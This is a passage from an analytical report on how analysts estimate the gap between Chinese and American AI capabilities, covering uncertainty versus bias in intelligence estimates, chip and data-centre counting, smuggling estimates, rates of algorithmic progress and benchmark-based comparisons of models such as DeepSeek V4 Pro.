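Chan also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so those priorities may change if the shortage eases. He told the committee that domestic companies had supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more of the market before 2023. Chinese factories were aiming to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Qian's warning applies to that target.

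Different aims do not mean that a country is weak. Chan had earlier written a newspaper essay headlined "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant, the U.S. Will Be Irrelevant", which he discussed with the newsletter writer Grace Shao. He thinks China is strong in areas that a ranking of language models does not measure.

### Hidden advances and uses that tests miss

Qian's three cases about the inputs to AI cover talent, electricity and data. None directly covers algorithmic efficiency, the input outsiders see least. She shows that China's visible resources are less useful than they look, but a laboratory with few staff and too few chips could still find a better training method and keep it secret.

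Qian replies by asking whether each supposed Chinese advantage matters for pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown by American companies. For both talent and electricity she answers "Not much". She argues, for example, that China could not turn extra power into a serious lead while it was still short of chips. Her argument is about the near term, so it leaves open whether a Chinese advantage could matter in ten years. She was writing after July 2026, when the staff writer Aqib Zakaria said in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was "shattering that illusion" of a growing American lead. She still thought the evaluations showed China clearly behind.

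ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that there is little reason to expect a laboratory short of chips to find better algorithms faster than one with plenty, because testing new methods takes compute. It also argues that much of China's progress depends on following closely behind American companies. It puts China about six or seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months without this help. On that estimate, judging China only by its latest models overstates what its developers could achieve alone.

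The same article suggests that more of the hidden capability may be American. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. This could change. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some Chinese laboratories have started to withhold the parameters of their latest models, which leaves outsiders less to examine.

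Test scores may also be a poor guide to how widely people use a model. Hindustan Times' *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* reported in July 2026 that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese, and that only one of the top ten was American. But OpenRouter's ranking leaves out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Google, and 80,000 Hours puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A ranking on one service is the kind of example Qian warns against generalizing from.

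Usage still matters. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, argues that cheap models good enough for mass adoption can erode the American leaders' profits without ever matching their models. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* proposes defining a lead by what a particular user can get done. A company that must run AI on its own computers without needing the developer's permission may get more done with an open Chinese model than with a better American one available only over the internet.

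Qian treats commercialisation, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy as separate from progress at the frontier. That is a fair answer to someone who cites them as reasons against slowing the development of the most advanced models, but it does not help a defence ministry work out what it would face in a war. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies "have long sought to use AI" for both defence and attack, but he gave no measure of their success. A model that is seven months behind on a coding test may be good enough to sort satellite images or plan supply routes, and how far an army has adopted such a model depends more on its officers, equipment and training than on the model's score.

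## The case that opacity widens the range without fixing a direction

Some writers blame Washington for missing DeepSeek, while others, like Qian, think Americans exaggerate Chinese AI. Both groups trace the error to what analysts and officials do, such as treating export controls as a ceiling or mistaking ambitions for achievements. Neither argument requires secrecy itself to push estimates up or down. On the third view, secrecy only makes an estimate less certain, and something else must make it too high or too low.

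### Range and bias

Psychologists distinguish bias, which is error that runs mostly one way, from noise, which is error that scatters. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticize intelligence training for concentrating on bias and giving "virtually no attention" to noise. The two need different remedies. If ten analysts guess a rival's algorithmic efficiency and their errors scatter, the average will usually be more accurate than a typical guess. If all ten wrongly assume that the rival has made no hidden improvements, averaging will not remove the resulting error.

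A rival's algorithmic efficiency has a definite value that its own engineers can measure, so outsiders are uncertain only because they don't know it. Risk analysts call this epistemic uncertainty, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) draws it as a widening band around a central estimate. More secrecy makes the band wider but need not move the centre.

Secrecy hides failures as well as advances. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, neither government has an incentive to disclose "either progress or constraints", nor do the companies under it.

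Estimates of a single secretive project can be too high in some respects and too low in others, as they were for North Korea's missile programme. Robert Walpole, then the American national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programmes, reviewed the record in *Statement for the Record to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security* (Walpole, 2000). According to his review, analysts had expected flight tests of the Taepo Dong missiles years before they happened. They were roughly right about when North Korea would have a rocket with intercontinental potential, but they underestimated the Taepo Dong-1 because they did not know until its launch that it had a third stage.

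One objection is that secrecy can only make outsiders underestimate AI companies, because a company's best internal model is at least as good as its best released one. That is true of internal models, but an analyst who knows that companies hold models back can adjust the estimate for the typical delay before release. The estimate is biased when the analyst assumes that companies have nothing better than what they have released.

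### A worked example

Suppose an analyst knows that a rival's best project has 100 units of compute. Her best guess is that its algorithmic efficiency, A, is 2, but she knows this only to within a factor of three. Her uncertainty is lognormal, which means that errors of equal ratio are equally likely, so A is as likely to be above 6 as below 2/3. If a factor of three is one standard deviation, there is about a two-in-three chance that A lies between those limits.

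Her median estimate of the rival's effective compute is 100 × 2 = 200, and the true figure is as likely to be above that as below it. The other figures follow from the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10:

mean ÷ median = exp(σ² / 2) ≈ 1.8

90th percentile ÷ median = exp(1.28 × σ) ≈ 4.1

| Figure | Ratio to the median | Rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.24 | 49 |
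| Median | 1 | 200 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 366 |
| 90th percentile | 4.1 | 818 |

The mean is higher than the median because A cannot fall below zero but could be many times larger than the guess. A few very high possibilities pull the mean up, so there is about a 71 per cent chance that the true value of A is below it.

Suppose the analyst's own country has a project with an effective compute of 300. If she briefs the median, the rival appears to be a third behind. If she briefs the mean, it appears to be about a fifth ahead, and if she briefs the 90th percentile, it appears to have nearly three times her country's effective compute. All three figures come from the same evidence and beliefs, which give the rival about a 36 per cent chance of being ahead. Her range was centred, so the bias comes from her choice of which figure to brief.

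Better chip counts would help her very little, because nearly all of the range comes from A. If she knew the rival's compute only to within a factor of 1.5, rather than exactly, her combined uncertainty would be a factor of 3.2 instead of 3.

Time creates a different kind of bias. If efficiency triples every year, and a year later she updates the chip count but not A, her median will still be 200 when it should be 600. After two years it should be 1,800, nine times her estimate. Her original range offers little protection, since 600 is at its 84th percentile and 1,800 is at about its 98th.

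### From a range to a bias

Whoever chooses which part of the range to report can push an estimate up or down, but in defence planning they usually push it up. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told NATO that the figures its members had just heard for Soviet divisions were at the upper end of the American range (McNamara 1963). In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) he defended using high figures on purpose, arguing that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case". That is a reasonable way to decide how many missiles a deterrent needs, but it becomes an error when someone later quotes the planning figure as an estimate of what the rival has. Officials who expect more blame for a missed threat than for a false alarm have a further reason to choose a high figure.

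A choice of verb can have the same effect. Earlier American reports on foreign missiles had concentrated on what analysts thought most likely, while a 1998 commission under Donald Rumsfeld concentrated on what a country could do. The intelligence agencies' 1999 estimate covered both, but Thielmann (2003) objected in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that it gave "could" more prominence than "likely". Readers learned that Iraq could test an intercontinental missile "in a few years" and could more easily miss that nobody predicted it would. The published summary, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), records that some analysts thought this prominence gave too much credence to missiles that countries could develop.

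Officials have the same choice with AI forecasts. In April 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel gave mid-December 2026 as its average estimate for the arrival of an open-source model as capable as Claude Mythos, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. An official could have accurately cited this forecast to say that such a model might appear next month or that it might take two years.

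Anchoring means starting from a convenient number and adjusting it too little. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a 1999 book based on Richards Heuer's articles for CIA analysts, describes an experiment in its chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. Students estimated what percentage of United Nations members were in Africa. Those who started from 10 per cent ended at 25 on average, and those who started from 65 ended at 45. In AI, the natural anchors are things analysts can measure. Starting from a chip count or the efficiency of last year's models makes the estimate too low when methods are improving quickly, while starting from a count of data centres makes it too high when some of them stand idle.

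Anchoring also makes the range too narrow. Heuer notes that when people set a high and a low figure by adjusting a single best guess, the truth falls outside the range much more often than they expect. An analyst who said an estimate was accurate "within a factor of three" might have had grounds to say only "within a factor of five".

Analysts may also assume that the rival works as they do. The agencies used to treat a foreign missile as a threat only when it was ready for deployment in the American sense. Walpole explained that newer missile powers might make do with a single flight test and a handful of missiles, so the American standard dated the threat some years too late. In AI, the same assumption can lead to errors in either direction. Americans who expected everyone to need the best hardware underestimated DeepSeek, and those who assume that everyone is trying to build AGI may overestimate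 what Chinese spending will produce.

Finally, the range can disappear entirely as an estimate passes from analysts to leaders. In 2004 the Carnegie Endowment compared the classified 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons with the version released to the public. The public version left out a box giving the agencies' confidence in their main judgements. Only the classified version included their "low confidence" in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons. Where agencies disagreed, the public version used the phrase "most analysts believe" and almost never explained the dissent. In this case, the changes made the threat appear greater.

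Filtering does not necessarily do this, because readers tend to interpret vague words to fit what they already believe. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, asked colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Heuer describes two analysts who had worked on the same article and thought they agreed that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week". One meant a 30 per cent chance, and the other took it as 80 per cent. A minister who thinks China only copies will read "China could have an undisclosed advance" as a formality, while one who remembers R1 may read it as a warning.

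Attempts to correct a bias can produce the opposite bias. Mandel and Tetlock expect analysts who are warned only against overconfidence to become underconfident, and they cite studies that found underconfidence in real strategic forecasts. By the same reasoning, a government that tells its analysts never to miss another DeepSeek may get higher estimates that are no more accurate.

### Does compute settle the question anyway?

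All this would matter less if compute limited progress so firmly that hidden methods could not change the estimate. The AI Futures Project makes the strongest case that it does. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, kept China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Critics thought this underrated China, and the group replied that "in the end, it all comes down to compute."

It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about five times as many advanced AI chips as China, and it expected that ratio to hold through 2027 even with smuggling and more domestic production. It gave three reasons why better algorithms would not close the gap. First, algorithmic secrets leak, because companies hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and learn from using each other's models. Second, American developers were probably ahead anyway. Third, researchers need compute to test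 ideas, which limits how much extra talent helps. In the group's model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, with everyone as good as the best people alive, speeds up progress only 25 times.

The talent argument is weaker than those figures suggest. If each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, a 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times the workforce implies that four times the talent would make progress nearly twice as fast. The group says that a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers", but it would matter over two years. The group also doubts that China has such an advantage.

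If leaks prevent any country from keeping a better method to itself for long, A cannot differ much between rivals, and the analyst's factor of three is too wide. The table below gives the chance that a rival's effective compute matches the leader's, assuming a median estimate that their methods are equally good.

| Leader's compute compared with the rival's | A uncertain by a factor of two | A uncertain by a factor of three |
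|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 to 1 | 16% | 26% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 28% | 36% |

A five-to-one advantage in compute nearly settles who leads, but that is the ratio between countries, and models come from single projects. The AI Futures Project says that capability depends on how much compute goes into one project. In its scenario, China gathers 10 per cent of the world's compute into a national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. That moves the comparison from the top row to the lower two, where China has a fair chance of overcoming the American lead. Whether China concentrates its chips in this way matters more here than the exact width of the uncertainty about A. The group also concedes that if AI progresses more slowly than it expects, so that the decisive period comes in the 2030s, China will have had time to make its own chips and will be in a strong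 position.

R1 gives the compute argument some support. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites later analysis suggesting that a simple extrapolation of scaling laws, the formulas relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it, could have predicted how good R1 would be. On that account, compute did put bounds on R1's performance, but few people did the calculation.

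Distillation is harder to reconcile with this argument. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls, says their models came close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. If it is right about distillation, an American developer paid for part of the compute behind a Chinese model, and a count of China's chips would not include that compute.

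Compute may also limit a country more than it limits any one of its models. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than they affect individual training runs. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), America's larger total compute lets its companies deploy AI more widely and try more approaches. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how widely a rival can deploy AI than to how good its best model is.

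## How much capability can be inferred from compute

To infer a rival's AI capability from its compute, an analyst has to know how much compute it has and how much capability each unit yields. Outsiders can often estimate the amount of compute to within a factor of about two. Their estimates of capability per unit are much less accurate, but part of the uncertainty doesn't affect a comparison between the two countries, because it applies equally to both.

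### Finding data centres

As the counts in Koopmanschap and Barten showed, outsiders can trace most frontier AI chips to an owner but have matched far fewer to a building.

The best clue to a building's purpose is its cooling equipment, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Sites at that scale use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small hall stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s is less conspicuous because it can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

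The 10-megawatt limit on satellite detection comes from a single test, in which a program that sorted satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But if the rival is hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

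A secret site at the top of that range would add only about 5 per cent to China's total compute, on the figures given below, so it would hardly change an estimate of national capacity. It could matter much more if it were used for a single secret project. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100s could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so 100,000 would be enough for a few.

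Electricity records could help find such a site, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a rival's power company is unlikely to share its records.

Analysts can learn much more about a large site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia through satellite images from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. Only two of its three zones later got the heavy cooling that AI chips need. Epoch judged that a building was running when its structure was complete and the turning fans of its cooling towers had left coloured smears on the image. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside were further evidence. Epoch estimated the date of the next opening from a September 2026 local government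 notice about completion paperwork, allowing three months for installing servers.

They concluded that by August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. To convert megawatts to H100s, they had to assume which Huawei chips were inside and how full the racks were. For the racks, they used the reported occupancy rate for the whole district, about 76 per cent. An analyst who assumed Nvidia chips, at about one kilowatt per H100, would have estimated 170,000 H100s from the same 170 megawatts, about twice as many.

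The age of the images matters as well. The estimate for Horinger was 41,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, so someone using three-month-old images would have reported about half the newer figure. Even the August figure is only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's recent publications.

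### Counting chips, including smuggled ones

Analysts who count chips from sales records don't need to find every building, and they can also estimate the most that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not match to a company. This would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is the most a secret cluster could contain.

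Smuggling is the main known gap in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways, using H100 equivalents, a unit that weights chips by their speed at a standard kind of calculation. For the export end of the trade, Epoch added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025, and reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had caught about a quarter of the total, and perhaps as little as 10 per cent or as much as 80. For the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each was thought to handle.

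The export method gave a median of about 530,000 and the resale method about 700,000. Combined, they gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Their agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence, because both methods depend on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors missed.

These figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by legal import or domestic production, including Huawei's disputed output. An analyst who left out smuggled chips would therefore have understated China's compute by a factor of about 1.5, or 1.2 to 2.3 across the whole range.

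Customs statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large fits large-scale smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and considered its count almost certainly too low.

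Sometimes the records identify a buyer but not where its chips went. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites accounted for the equivalent of about 86,000. The rest may be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Chinese developers can also use chips outside China. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes such rented capacity, which American rules generally permit, with restrictions on the user and the purpose. A count by location would assign the chips in Malaysia to that country,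 and a count by owner would assign them to the cloud company.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even an exact national total would not show how much compute a particular laboratory has. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100s in December 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Analysts face the same problem with Alibaba and Tencent.

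Analysts also can't tell from a building whether its chips are training models or serving customers, because the same chips can do either and give off heat in both cases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, which includes training. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, also from Epoch AI, cites press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or customers. If two countries have equal chips, but one uses three-quarters of them for research and the other a quarter, the first has three times as much compute for improving its models.

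The unit used to measure compute can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, so the chips are less useful for training than their specifications suggest. For running models, memory and the connections between chips matter as well as speed. In November 2026 Epoch reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for these factors, while its ordinary measure of computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

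Despite these problems, the totals are informative. China had roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. The Chinese figure leaves out rented overseas capacity, so it somewhat understates what Chinese developers could use. Even so, the gap between China and the United States is too large to be eliminated by ordinary counting errors.

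### How fast methods improve

For several years the usual estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covered only pre-training. They used data on past language models to fit a formula that predicts performance from training resources and date, then used the effect of the date to estimate the rate of improvement. Epoch AI, where Ho works, now gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the yearly fall.

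Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and found about sixfold a year. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's position on that scale is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes, so the differences in capability should come mostly from compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

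e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give savings of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. When they used the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold.

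Estimates of catch-up are higher. To measure it, an analyst picks a score that some model has already reached, finds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a trend line to those models. A December 2025 analysis of this kind, included in Epoch AI's survey, found a median saving of 16-fold a year. Averaging the savings across scores, weighted by how reliable each estimate seemed, gave nearly 60-fold a year.

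The objections to these numbers are serious. Most of the lines pass through only a handful of models, and one of them implies a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Even more extreme rates appear when a developer trains a model wastefully and a rival soon matches it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

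Other problems have the same effect. Developers tune recent models to do well on the tests. If a developer distilled a small model from a larger one, the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also use more compute per answer, which a count of training compute misses. Even so, removing the models that seemed most likely to distort the result left a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. The analyst's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

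Catch-up rates show how little compute a follower needs to match what a leader did last year, which is useful to someone worried about a less well-equipped rival. They do not show how fast that rival can go beyond the leader, because matching a level someone else has reached is easier than surpassing it.

Epoch AI's best guess is that improvements in methods and data together give about a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold. Some of this must come from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out nearly six years apart, which would mean a million-fold gain at that rate, but their designs are not so different.

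Much of the gain from better algorithms may depend on scale. One set of experiments compared the Transformer, the design modern language models use, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to a run of 10^23 calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but such a run is about 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments and still far smaller than the largest recent ones. If the pattern holds, an analyst who assumes that a rival with less compute gains as much from the same method as a developer with more compute will overestimate the rival.

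### From uncertainty to months

Suppose an analyst last knew a rival's methods well two years ago. The rival's algorithmic efficiency would have risen 9-fold since then if it grew threefold a year, but 256-fold if it grew 16-fold a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 28.

Such factors become easier to compare as months of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency grows threefold as well, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A factor of f is then worth

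months = 12 × ln(f) / ln(15)

For a 28-fold difference this gives about 15 months. A twofold error in the chip count is worth about three.

The 15-fold pace is uncertain, but the results of Ho and colleagues provide a check on it. On their scale, doubling effective compute adds about 0.12 points (0.168 × ln 2). The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year, so a doubling equals about two and a half months of progress. The table gives both estimates.

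| Source of the difference | Factor | Months, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Months, on the scale of Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips left out of China's total | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Twofold error in a chip count | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Efficiency known only to within a factor of three | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| One country has ten times the compute | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Two years at threefold or at 16-fold | 28 | 15 | 12 |

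The last row overstates the uncertainty about the capability gap. If methods everywhere have improved 16-fold a year, the analyst's own country has also gained 256-fold over two years, and the ratio between the two countries has not changed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that between rival companies, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap" if both benefit equally. An analyst can be badly wrong about the general pace of progress and still be right about who is ahead. A 28-fold gap in efficiency would open only if, for two years, one country improved its methods 16-fold a year and the other threefold, without either learning from the other.

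Developers learn from each other. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less compute.

Suppose a rival copies every improvement six months late. If methods improve threefold a year, the rival's efficiency is a factor of 1.7 behind, which equals a little over two months of the leader's progress. If methods improve 16-fold a year, the rival is a factor of four behind, but the leader is also progressing faster, at about 80-fold a year, so the gap equals just under four months. Copying therefore reduces the analyst's uncertainty from 15 months to less than two. However, the six-month delay is an assumption, and the calculation fails for any method that a rival keeps secret.

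Either side could still be more efficient, since scarce compute encourages developers to use it carefully, while plentiful compute allows more experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch doubts that companies with less compute can make up a tenfold shortage by inventing or copying methods, though it thinks distillation might narrow the gap severalfold.

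In the table, a tenfold compute shortage corresponds to a gap of about ten months. If distillation and other shortcuts recovered a factor of three, the remaining gap would be about five months, slightly below the six or seven that comparisons of released models have suggested. Nobody has measured that factor of three, so this estimate shows only that the compute figures and the test results are compatible.

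### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A model trained with less compute is sometimes better than one trained with more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's simplified example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as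 GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, and that competition from Anthropic and others pushed it to release something sooner.

An outsider who ranked the two models by the size of their final training runs would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's total spending on research compute would have been a better guide, since by press projections it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The compute used for experiments can therefore indicate a model's capability better than the size of its final training run, but it is harder to observe because it is spread over many small jobs.

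A saving of this size also breaks a smooth trend. Ho and colleagues found that a September 2024 forecast based on earlier models would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models appeared soon afterward. An analyst who applied an average rate of improvement to a rival in such a year would also underestimate its progress.

GPT-5 fits a wider pattern that affects how errors in compute estimates convert into months of progress. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but they did not always produce the best models. If the compute behind the best models grew only about 1.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold a year, effective compute grew less than fivefold a year, and a twofold error in a chip count equals more than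 five months of progress instead of three. If methods improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch's best guess, effective compute grew about 15-fold a year and the same error again equals three months.

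## What released models reveal, and what stays internal

An analyst who can run a rival's model can measure its capabilities without knowing how much compute or which methods went into it. To measure the capability gap, the analyst finds the American model that performs about as well as the best Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. Yet estimates made in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and Chinese state media have quoted a figure that is a percentage rather than a number of months.

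### How CAISI turns test scores into months

The most detailed public estimate by a government covers V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave it nine tests in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public. These were a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation and PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. Private tests matter because a model that saw the questions during training will score better than its ability warrants. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

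To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. V4 Pro would therefore have about a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and about an 88 per cent chance of solving one that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time.

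CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The scores on each test show where the disagreement comes from.

| Test | Field | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 32% | 46% | 71% |
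| PortBench (not public) | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

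Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the first three tests account for most of the gap. The table supports this. V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6 on the other six tests and ahead on four of them. But most of those six are too easy to separate good models from very good ones, since all three models score at least 90 per cent on four of the six. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. Its evaluation still has weaknesses, because outsiders cannot check PortBench, and CAISI ran only some of the cyber tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically.

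Brand and Lambert also object that the testers may not bring out a model's full abilities. CAISI and Epoch AI run coding tasks with a simple program and a fixed budget, while developers train their models to work inside specialised tools such as Claude Code. Results from simple set-ups suggest that models cannot yet move an application to another programming language, although somebody has already converted Bun, a widely used developer tool, with a million lines of changes. Better tools would raise every model's score, so it is unclear whether they would widen or narrow the gap. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

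Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber security to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These results do not establish that the gap had shrunk from the eight months measured for V4 Pro to six, because they include no test of abstract reasoning, one of the fields in which V4 Pro had done worst.

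### Why other estimates differ

Other groups use different tests or compare different sets of models. Epoch AI tracks the best Chinese and American models on its own index, which also uses item response theory, and has a separate series for open and closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures cyber skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), places Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a public test, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

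| Source | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber security |
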